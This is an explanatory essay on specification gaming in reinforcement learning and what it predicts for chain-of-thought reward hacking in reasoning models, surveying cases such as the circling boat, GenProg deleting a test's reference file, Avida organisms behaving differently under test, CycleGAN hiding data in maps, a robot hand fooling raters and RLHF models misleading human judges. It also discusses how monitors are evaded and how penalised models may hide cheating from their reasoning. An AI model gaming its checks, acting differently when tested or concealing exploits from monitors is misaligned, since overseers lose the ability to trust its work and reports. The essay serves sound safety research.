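# Specification gaming in reinforcement learning as a precedent for chain-of-thought reward hacking

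## What specification gaming is and what it is said to predict

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective of a task without achieving what the task's designer intended. In *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare it to a student copying another's homework, which earns the mark but teaches the student nothing. Game-playing programs and simulated robots have behaved this way for decades. More recently, so have reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that these newer models have the same problem and can make it worse.

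If so, developers might also learn from the old cases what to expect when they try to train the cheating away by grading the chain of thought. How much they can learn depends on what one takes the cases to predict, which depends on how the training works.

### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a system, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, and a program scores the result with a number called the reward. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a home-cleaning robot that earns positive reward for moving a mug towards the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called the policy. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the situation and outputs a probability for each possible next action. Most attempts early in training go badly, but some score better than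 others. The training algorithm adjusts the network to make the higher-scoring actions more likely, and the agent tries again, often millions of times.

The algorithm uses only the reward number, so it strengthens a lucky accident as much as a proper success with the same score. It can strengthen only behavior the agent has tried, so a flaw in the reward stays harmless until the agent happens upon it.

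The reward has to come from something a computer can measure. A tidy house or a well-written program is hard to measure, so designers pick a measurable stand-in, the proxy reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe a Lego task in which researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Flipping the block over also raises that face and is easier than lifting and placing it, so the arm learned to flip it. A better specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the block to line up with the blue one, but designers can easily leave out such a condition.

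Designers often reward progress along the way, because an agent rewarded only at the end may never succeed often enough to learn, but this makes the reward harder to get right. One boat-racing agent, rewarded for hitting targets along the course, ended up going in circles. Another option is to train a second network on human judgements and use its output as the reward, but that output is still a proxy for what people want and can be inaccurate.

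### What counts as gaming

Reward hacking is specification gaming in which a system trained with reinforcement learning gains reward through a flaw in how its designers award it. The term "specification gaming" also covers evolutionary algorithms, which copy and vary the best-scoring designs in a population. Usage in the literature is looser. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) keeps "reward hacking" for exploits learned in training, and looks separately at models that game their instructions in deployment, when they no longer receive reward. Such models may be repeating behavior they learned in training.

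Specification gaming is different from a plain bug, though a bug can make it possible. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's faulty physics allowed. The gaming was the policy that training developed to exploit this fault. The designers had assumed sound physics, probably without realizing it, and real-world tasks rest on many similar assumptions.

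A solution counts as gaming only if it scores highly while defeating the purpose of the task. A robot that falls over is not gaming, because it fails to earn its reward as well as failing to walk. Identifying gaming therefore requires someone to say what the purpose was, and people can disagree about that. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo shocked expert players with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, and the move turned out to be brilliant. Krakovna and colleagues put that move on the same spectrum as the flipped block, and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart.

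Specification gaming is most often confused with goal misgeneralisation, in which the system learns the wrong goal even though the reward is correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that earned reward only for visiting coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, an expert bot moved through the same space, and following it worked very well. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that one too and kept receiving negative rewards.

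A policy that games its specification scores well on a faulty reward, while a misgeneralised policy scores badly on a sound one once conditions change. The two failures also need different remedies. In another example from Shah and colleagues, an agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after all the monsters were dead, neglecting the apples that earned it reward. Training on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, fixed the problem without any change to the reward. Longer episodes would not have fixed a fault in the reward itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that one system can have both faults at once.

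### Reasoning models and the text they write

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its policy is the rule it uses to pick the next token. A reasoning model has been trained further, with reinforcement learning, to write intermediate steps before it answers or acts. These steps are its chain of thought (CoT).

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the policy writes 16 outputs, each consisting of reasoning and then an answer. A program compares the answer with the known solution, or runs the code against a set of tests, and adds some reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags. The algorithm then compares each output's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

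$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Outputs with a positive $A_i$ become more probable, and outputs with a negative $A_i$ become less probable. Suppose four of the 16 answers pass and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0. Each passing output gets an $A_i$ of about +1.7, and each failing output gets about −0.6. Because $A_i$ applies to the whole output, the reasoning before a passing answer becomes more probable too, whatever it contains. If one of the four had passed by switching off the tests, it would get +1.7 like the others.

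With this method DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition, and its reward placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score the reasoning tasks, because it had seen this lead to reward hacking in large training runs. The reward for the finished R1, however, included the share of words in the chain of thought (CoT) that were in the intended language, and for harmlessness a learned model scored the entire response, including the reasoning. Both are examples of CoT pressure, meaning any part of the training reward that depends on the content of the chain of thought. DeepSeek added them because readers disliked text that mixed English and Chinese, and because the reasoning might contain something harmful.

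Pressure of this kind matters because other people want to use the chain of thought (CoT) to monitor the model. A CoT monitor is a second model that reads the chain of thought and flags signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with signatories from most of the leading laboratories, explains why this might work. When the reward depends only on the outcome, an incriminating sentence in the reasoning does not lower the reward, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to remove it. According to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), models about to subvert a coding task often wrote "Let's hack", which is much easier to spot than a trick buried in 10,000 lines of code.

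Korbak and colleagues separate two reasons why a model might write such things down. The first is that it may have to, because a long enough series of steps does not fit inside the network's internal computation and the intermediate results must pass through the text. Written reasoning is load-bearing when the model could not carry out a behaviour without it. The second reason is that the model may merely tend to write its plans down, in which case it could stop and lose nothing. The first reason is more robust, but it applies to fewer tasks than it used to. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite OpenAI's report that its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can do a much larger set of tasks with no chain of thought.

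### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Researchers ask several different things of a chain of thought, and good marks on one do not carry over to the next.

Legibility is whether a person can follow the text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) encoded good reasoning in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. This preserved every step of the reasoning but made it unreadable to a person.

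A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question, but answers B when a note says that a professor favours B. Its chain of thought for B argues from first principles and never mentions the professor. That reasoning is readable but unfaithful, because it leaves out the note that changed the answer.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a property of a model's behaviour from what it is shown. It depends on the monitor as much as on the model, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) stresses. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the monitor failed. A model, reasoning in plain English throughout, claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program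 overflow its memory. Three language models acting as a jury all accepted the analysis, even though they had the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. Human reviewers rejected it because the functions in question all stop at the same null character.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the three diverge. Training shapes the chain of thought to help produce a high-reward output. A monitor then uses the same text to predict something about that output, although training did not shape the text for that purpose.

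### Three predictions

People who call the old cases a precedent for reasoning models may be making any of three claims, and evidence for the weakest is often used to support the strongest.

The mildest prediction is exploitation, meaning that a trained system will use gaps in its reward. This follows fairly directly from how the algorithm works, provided that the agent reaches the gap in its attempts and earns more reward by using it. Krakovna and colleagues add that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so better systems should need more careful specifications. Researchers can test the prediction with a honeypot environment, a training task with a deliberate loophole whose use can be detected automatically.

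Displacement is the further claim that penalising the exploits designers have detected moves the system to exploits they have not. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, argues that if a system rates $X$ best and the designers add a penalty $P$ meant to rule out $X$, the next-best option may be some $X'$ that closely resembles $X$ but does not trigger $P$. *Reward Function Design* puts the idea more bluntly, observing that a penalty for lying looks just like a penalty for getting caught lying, since the learner receives the same number either way.

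Even if exploitation occurs in every task, displacement may not. In noughts and crosses, for example, an agent banned from the centre square has no equivalent square to move to. Displacement requires a task with many near-equivalent exploits and a detector that misses some of them, and the missed exploits must still yield more reward than doing the task properly. Otherwise, the penalty may produce an agent that does the task as intended. Displacement is a form of monitor evasion, which is any learned change in behaviour, wording or internal activity that lowers a monitor's accuracy.

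The boldest and most specific prediction is obfuscated reward hacking, in which a model whose reward depends on its reasoning keeps the exploit but drops the words that reveal it. OpenAI reported an instance in 2025, in which the model cheated somewhat less than before but its monitor almost always missed the cheating. Displacement alone would not have predicted this, because a model under the same pressure might have switched to a new exploit and written out the plan in full, in terms the monitor failed to recognise. Obfuscation requires that the model can still carry out the old exploit without writing the words that revealed it.

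The effect of penalising written plans to cheat depends on how well the cheat works without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding model passes its tests 30% of the time when it tries to solve the problem, 90% when it uses a cheat it plans in writing, and 60% when it uses the same cheat with nothing written down. Without a penalty, training favours the written cheat. If the reward is cancelled whenever the monitor reads a plan to cheat, training drifts towards the silent cheat, because it passes twice as often as real work. This can happen without any intention to deceive. But if the cheat is intricate and the silent version works only 10% of the time, the same penalty makes real work the most rewarded option.

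Spillover is a change in the chain of thought caused by rewards or penalties applied only to the final output. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same network weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a penalty on the answer may change the reasoning too. Spillover has no counterpart in a boat-racing agent or a robot arm, which wrote nothing before acting. Cases involving such agents bear directly on exploitation and sometimes on displacement, but they can offer only an analogy for obfuscation. The closest candidates are cases in which an agent learned to look successful to whoever was scoring it.

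## The catalogue of cases and how it was compiled

Most of the old cases that people cite today come from one spreadsheet. Victoria Krakovna, first author of the 2020 DeepMind article, published it in April 2018 with 30 entries merged from existing lists by the essayist Gwern Branwen, the AI researchers Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, and a large group of digital-evolution researchers led by Joel Lehman. They had done most of the work of finding and summarising the cases. Krakovna put the summaries into a common format, shortened some of them and decided which cases to include.

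### How a case gets onto the list

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) gathered the cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* by writing to mailing lists for people who evolve programs and simulated creatures. They asked for first-hand accounts of results that had surprised the experimenters, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. In some, evolution maximised a badly chosen score or exploited a bug. Others describe solutions that were better than anyone expected or that resembled something in nature, and these need not involve gaming.

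Branwen came to the subject through a probably false story in which an army trains a neural network to spot tanks in photographs, but the network learns to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead. For *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen collected many versions of the story, found that they contradicted one another and could trace none of them to a real experiment. The essay ends with a list of better-documented cases to use instead, and Krakovna took about ten entries from that list.

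Krakovna included only behaviours that were "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", but this rule leaves room for argument. One genetic algorithm was meant to design an oscillator and instead produced a radio that picked up an oscillating signal from nearby computers. The circuit did oscillate, and Branwen wonders whether the case is better evidence about the laboratory than about the objective. In the game Elevator Action, an agent stayed on the first floor and repeatedly killed the same enemy for a small reward. Its trainers remarked that it was only maximising the score, as they had asked, though this was not what they wanted.

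Anyone can propose a case through an online form, and the first 20 additions came in that way. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had counted around 60 examples. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the spreadsheet with entries up to 2021, has 62. A later copy, confusingly titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69 cases of specification gaming, the newest from 2023.

The later copy has nine entries that the earlier one lacks, and six of these are about language models. Two of these six are conversations with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened one user and tried to persuade another that 16 December 2022 was still in the future. They do not clearly fit Krakovna's rule, because the entries list the chatbot's faulty objective as predicting the most likely next word, and a threat is not obviously a way to score well at that. Altogether, seven of the 69 entries involve language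 models, and none involves a reasoning model.

### Rewards for making progress

Many of the best-known cases come from reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent extra reward on the way to its goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first reward scheme paid the agent for steering at the goal and had no penalty for turning back. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward while heading towards the goal and losing none while heading away.

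The list's entry mistakenly describes the bicycle as circling the goal, in wording that also appears on Branwen's page. Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that it circled its starting point. The error doesn't change the lesson, but it suggests that some entries were copied from list to list without anyone checking the original papers.

A football-playing robot also learned to repeat a rewarded action, in a similar but shorter loop. David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in football. The robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as it could.

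Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general repair in 1999, called potential-based shaping. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, explains it with a bicycle of his own. The designer first gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is usually higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, its extra reward is

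$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. The agent gains when it moves to a state with higher potential, and it has to pay when it moves back.

Suppose a bicycle can go round a loop of three states, A, B and C, with potentials 0, 3 and 6, and that $\gamma$ is 1. The table compares this scheme with a simple bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal.

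| Step | Simple bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | +3 | 3 − 0 = +3 |
| B to C | +3 | 6 − 3 = +3 |
| C back to A | 0 | 0 − 6 = −6 |
| Whole lap | +6 | 0 |

In Klassen's example each step also costs 1 and reaching the goal pays 100. With those numbers, a lap under the simple bonus earns 6 − 3 = 3, so after 34 laps the agent has collected more than the goal would have paid. Under the potential-based reward each lap loses 3, and the agent does best by going to the goal. Changing the potentials would not help it to profit from circling, because every potential enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

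$$[\Phi(B)-\Phi(A)] + [\Phi(C)-\Phi(B)] + [\Phi(A)-\Phi(C)] = 0$$

When $\gamma$ is less than 1, a single lap no longer comes to exactly zero, but the extra rewards over the agent's whole future still cancel in the same way:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the potential of the starting state is left, and the agent can't change it, so shaping adds the same total to every policy. Klassen shows the same thing for individual actions. If $Q(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, then shaping changes it to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action available in $s$, the best action stays the best. Shaping can still make learning faster, particularly if the potential is a good estimate of how much reward the agent can earn from each state.

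Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem guarantees that an optimal policy for the shaped reward is also optimal for the original one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by identifying every change to a reward that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Neither result helps if the original reward is wrong, since the shaping then preserves an unwanted policy.

### The boat and the bricks

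OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that the company had included in an internal benchmark of racing games. The game rewards players for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

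Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets in the boat race as a badly designed shaping reward, and note that shaping can change the optimal policy when it is not potential-based. That diagnosis fits the bicycle case better than the boat race. According to OpenAI, the agent was rewarded for hitting the targets and got no separate reward for finishing. Potential-based shaping would have had no correct objective to preserve, so the designers would first have had to add one.

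OpenAI suggested other repairs: training the agent to imitate human players, asking people to rate its runs, or working out a common-sense reward from many similar games. The post reports no test of any of them on the boat.

The block-stacking arm is better documented. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, gave a simulated arm 7.5 seconds to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. When they rewarded only the finished stack, the arm did not learn the task. They then tried a reward of 0.125 for getting close to the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. The arm learned to grasp but got no further until they added rewards that rose smoothly as the distances shrank.

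Branwen quotes a passage in which the researchers describe several failures they ran into while training the arm to stack bricks. Sometimes the arm picked up the brick with a grip that didn't work for stacking. Sometimes it didn't stack at all, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. Sometimes it flipped the brick over, because the researchers had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick.

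Krakovna's list includes only the flip, which is the funniest of the three failures but no worse in practice than an arm that keeps holding its brick. The entry also omits that the arm reliably learned to stack with the finished reward and a more efficient algorithm. This took fewer than 10 million steps, which Popov and colleagues estimated to be under ten hours of practice on 16 robots.

### Faults in the simulator

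A sensible reward can still go wrong if the environment does not work as the designer believes. Karl Sims found this in 1994 when he evolved simulated creatures built from blocks. Some creatures bred for swimming speed twitched their bodies, which accumulated small errors in the simulated physics and moved them through the water impossibly fast. Others, bred for jumping, got free energy by clapping body parts together because the simulator handled collisions incorrectly.

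In a passage that Branwen quotes, Sims warned that any such bug "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". When Taylor and Massey rebuilt his system in 2001, they had to add a wide range of checks because their creatures kept breaking the physics engine.

Sims also evolved creatures that grew very tall and reached high speeds by falling over. The fault was in the score rather than the physics, so fixing the simulator would not have helped. Sims left vertical movement out of the speed score and advised that land creatures might need a further safeguard against falling over.

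In 1998 Robert Feldt evolved programs for landing aircraft and scored them on how little force the landing put on the plane. One program produced forces so large that they caused a numeric overflow in the simulator, which recorded zero force and gave the landing a perfect score. A real landing of that kind would have destroyed the aircraft. Rejecting any force outside the range the simulator could represent would have prevented this error.

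An evolutionary algorithm found a bug in the commercial game Q*bert. After a certain series of jumps, the game did not advance to the next round. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million points. The researchers did not know why this happened.

The 2019 agent R2D3 is a cleaner test because its developers fixed the bug it exploited and trained it again. Its task was to stack two blocks so that one stayed in contact with a sensor on a wall. R2D3 learned to press a block against the sensor in a precise way that kept the sensor on after contact ended. After the fix, the agent learned to stack the blocks properly.

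R2D3 had also learned partly from human demonstrations, and every demonstrator had done the task as intended. OpenAI had hoped demonstrations might prevent the kind of gaming its boat agent had shown. They did not prevent it here, probably because R2D3 was also learning from reward and could improve on the demonstrations.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that false assumptions matter outside simulators too, even though the real world has no simulator bugs. They imagine a traffic management system whose designers assume that the routing software is secure. A capable enough agent might find a vulnerability in that software and use it. The example works as an argument about what could happen, but it is hypothetical, and most of the recorded exploits of this kind took place inside simulators and games.

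### Tests that did not test the task

Programmers usually judge code by running tests on it, but a program can pass a test without doing its job. GenProg, an automatic debugging system, uses a genetic algorithm to alter a faulty program until it passes its tests. Westley Weimer described two of its failures in 2013, and *Specification Gaming Examples* gives the tests involved.

In one case, GenProg had to repair a program that sorted lists. The test checked only that the output was in sorted order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. The test should also have checked that the output contained the same items as the input.

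In the other case, the test compared the program's output with a file containing the correct output. GenProg deleted that file and had the program output nothing, so the two matched. It is safer to keep the reference file where the program cannot change it. Adding more conditions to the comparison would have been a poor repair, because the program could still tamper with the file.

Both exploits resemble behavior seen in coding models today. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes AI agents that hard-code the answers to automated tests or exploit the tests themselves. GenProg found its exploits by trying random changes to a program and keeping the ones that scored well.

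An older case involves Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote to discover useful rules of thumb. Eurisko assigned credit to rules that had produced valuable ideas. One rule searched for the ideas with the highest value and added its own name to them as their author. Lenat then prevented the rules from changing the core of the program, a fix much like protecting the reference file.

Measures of text quality have similar gaps. In 2017 researchers at Salesforce trained a model to write summaries and scored it with ROUGE, which measures how many phrases a summary shares with a reference. When they trained it on ROUGE alone, the model wrote summaries that scored well but were largely gibberish. They had to add a second training objective to get readable summaries.

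### What the list can prove

Some entries rest on thin evidence. A Hacker News comment is the source for an image classifier that learned to infer labels from where files sat on a hard drive. The account of a robot vacuum cleaner that drove backwards because it had no bumper sensors on its back comes from a tweet, and the later copy omits it. But the people who ran the boat, brick and R2D3 experiments described what happened themselves, and Lehman and colleagues also took their anecdotes from the experimenters. Even without the doubtful entries, the catalogue would have enough cases to show that gaming is real.

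The cases also come from very different systems, including evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning agents, language models and Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s. This range makes it hard to attribute them all to a quirk of one algorithm.

The list cannot show how often gaming happens. Each entry records a flaw that some system found, but nobody recorded the systems that missed a similar flaw or did the task as intended. The 69 entries could have come from a thousand training runs or from ten million. The growth from 30 entries to 69 doesn't mean that gaming became more common either, since the number of entries depends on how many people heard of the list and filled in the form. To measure rates, researchers need honeypot environments, which contain deliberately planted flaws.

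Any list of these cases is too short. Lehman and colleagues explain that experimenters usually treat a surprise of this kind as a nuisance, fix the bug and carry on, so most cases are never published. The lists are also skewed, because the cases that circulate are the ones that make good stories, such as the flipped brick. Dull exploits are probably under-represented, and they may be more common.

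The list mainly supports one of the three predictions, exploitation, and in a weaker form than people sometimes take from it. It shows that many kinds of trained system can exploit a faulty objective, but not that a system will do so whenever it finds a flaw that would raise its score, because the list leaves out flaws that systems found but did not exploit.

The catalogue contains much less evidence for displacement, because its dozens of cases are mostly different loopholes in different tasks. A list that long makes it sound naive to say that the designer should just close the loophole, but a case supports displacement only if it follows one system through a repair and shows it moving to another exploit. Few entries do this, and in some of the better-documented ones the repair held. R2D3 learned to stack once the bug was fixed, and so did Popov's arm once the reward was corrected.

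The best evidence for displacement comes from the game Road Runner. Agents learn to die near the end of the first level because this sends them back to repeat a stretch where they earn more points than they would on the second level. In 2017 Saunders and colleagues trained a second network, the Blocker, to recognise and block actions that would kill the agent. The agent sometimes found ways of dying that looked different from the Blocker's training examples, and could then learn a new version of the same exploit.

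That is displacement, but the Blocker still cut deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. Saunders and colleagues described the agent's search as random, so the agent did not need to understand the Blocker to get past it.

A story from Alex Irpan supports the same point. A researcher rewarded a simulated robot hand for driving in a nail, and the hand punched the nail instead of using the hammer. When the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail. Irpan says he heard this second-hand and has seen no video of it, so the story is a good illustration but weak evidence.

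The list includes no reasoning models, so it has no examples of obfuscated reward hacking. The closest entries are the few in which a system misled its evaluator, such as a robot hand that hovered in front of the camera so that it seemed to be holding a ball.

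## Cases in which a system misled its evaluator

Most systems in the catalogue had no evaluator checking their work. In a few cases, a person or a program did check it, and the system ended up passing the check without doing what the check was meant to test. These cases are the closest precedent in the older record for a model that hides its cheating. Four have first-hand sources, but only two of those sources contain measurements.

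### The hand in front of the ball

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced the hand-written reward with human judgement. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, explain the method. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward predictor learns to score behaviour so that the preferred clip gets the higher total. If two clips have totals $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

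$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

People should prefer a clip that scores 2 to one that scores 1 about 73% of the time. The agent trains on the predicted scores while people continue to compare new clips. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average.

The robot hand appears in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post announcing this work. The robot's task was to grasp an object. Instead, it put its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. Krakovna and colleagues credit the case to the research paper, but the paper has no grasping task. The blog post describes the case in a couple of sentences and an animation, and does not report how many raters the robot fooled or how often.

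The raters saw a flat picture, so they had little information about depth. OpenAI did not describe how the agent learned the trick, but given the training method, it probably found it by chance. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, and some of its movements will bring the hand into line with the ball. If raters prefer those clips, the predictor scores them higher and the agent repeats the movement. Lining up the hand with the ball is easier than grasping it, so the agent would probably do it by accident much sooner.

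Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were more optimistic about human oversight in *Learning through human feedback*, a companion post from DeepMind. They wrote that a person using this method can spot and correct undesired behaviour. They described a failure in the game Pong, where an agent learned to hit the ball back and forth endlessly instead of trying to win points. This happened when people stopped giving feedback early in training, so the predictor had to extrapolate to situations nobody had rated.

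More feedback can correct a predictor like that one, but it would not have helped with the hand, because the raters themselves were wrong and each new comparison would have taught the predictor the same mistake. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Unlike random errors, the errors caused by an illusion that fools every rater in the same way do not average out. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth, and reported that this fixed the problem.

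### The organisms that played dead

Avida is software in which small computer programs, called organisms, copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. An organism that performs certain calculations on the numbers it receives gets to run faster, so it copies itself faster. Charles Ofria, who directed the Michigan State University laboratory that worked on Avida, wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. To isolate that effect, he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster.

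Lehman and colleagues report that Ofria set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred, put the mutant in a separate test environment and measure how fast it copied itself there. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise.

Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. A mutant that did this looked slow in the test, so it survived, and it then copied itself at full speed in the main environment, where the numbers were different. The test itself had produced this behaviour, since stopping on particular inputs would not have helped an organism that nobody was testing.

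Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Some organisms now performed the speed-boosting calculations only some of the time, and chance decided whether they did so during the test. Suppose an organism performs them with probability $p$. It passes the test with probability $1-p$, and afterwards benefits with probability $p$, so the chance that it both passes and then benefits is

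$$p(1-p)$$

An organism gains from passing only if it sometimes performs the calculations, but it never passes if it always performs them. In this simple model, the best strategy is to perform them half the time, which is also the rate Lehman and colleagues use as their example.

The fix that worked was to track copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and delete any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors, so a lucky result on one test no longer helped. As with the agent in Road Runner, closing one loophole had led the system to another. This time the new exploit arose without anyone designing or looking for it, because random mutation produced variants and the test removed the ones it could detect.

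Lehman and colleagues give no figures for any of this, so it remains an anecdote, although Ofria is a co-author of the paper. He had already told part of the story to the magazine *Discover* (2005), in more human terms. In that version, the organisms tricked him and said "Let's play dead" when they met the test. They also stopped processing numbers, whereas in the later account they stopped copying themselves.

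### The photograph hidden in the map

CycleGAN is a method for turning one kind of image into another, such as an aerial photograph into a street map, without matched pairs to learn from. It trains a network $F$ that turns photographs into maps and a network $G$ that turns maps into photographs. Two further networks check whether the outputs look like real maps and real photographs. A reconstruction loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, measures how much an image changes on a round trip:

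$$\lVert G(F(x)) - x \rVert + \lVert F(G(y)) - y \rVert$$

Here $x$ is a photograph and $y$ is a map. The designers hoped $F$ would have to put the photograph's content into the map's visible features.

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps and noticed that the reconstructed photographs contained details that seemed to be missing from the maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed that area as plain grey, but $G$ reproduced every dot when it reconstructed the photograph. When the researchers raised the map's contrast, they found faint, fine-grained variation in areas that had looked empty.

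To find where the maps stored information about the photographs, the researchers added noise to the maps and measured how much the reconstructed photographs changed. Noise with a standard deviation of about three brightness levels out of 256, too little to see, did almost as much damage as stronger noise. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varied slowly across the image, did little harm. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a faint, fine pattern, not in the roads and buildings that a person would look at.

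The loss more or less required the system to hide information in the map. Many photographs correspond to the same map, because a map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of each tree. A map with nothing hidden in it can't contain enough information to rebuild the photograph exactly, but the loss penalised every missing detail. The two checks tested whether the map looked real and whether $G$ could recover the photograph, but not whether the information used to recover it was visible.

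CycleGAN's training algorithm calculates how a small change to each network would alter the loss. Because this calculation runs back through $G$ into $F$, it shows directly which faint changes to the map would improve the reconstruction. CycleGAN therefore did not have to find the trick by trial and error, as the robot hand presumably did. Both networks adapted, and as training went on, $G$ needed smaller and smaller changes to a map to produce a given photograph.

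Chu and colleagues proposed storing the missing details openly in an extra channel of the map, so that $F$ would no longer need to hide them. They left testing this idea to future work.

### Language models that convinced their raters

Companies now train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a descendant of the 2017 method. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* whether RLHF makes models more correct or only more convincing.

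The researchers used two tasks. In one, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. They trained the question-answering model in two ways, with a reward model fitted either to judgements of similar arguments or to general preferences from a website where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, because a pilot study had shown that human raters mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

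Raters then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged answers to the questions had three minutes each and could consult the passage. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Training | Rater errors, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | Rise in approval (points) |
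|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, the raters did worse than chance.

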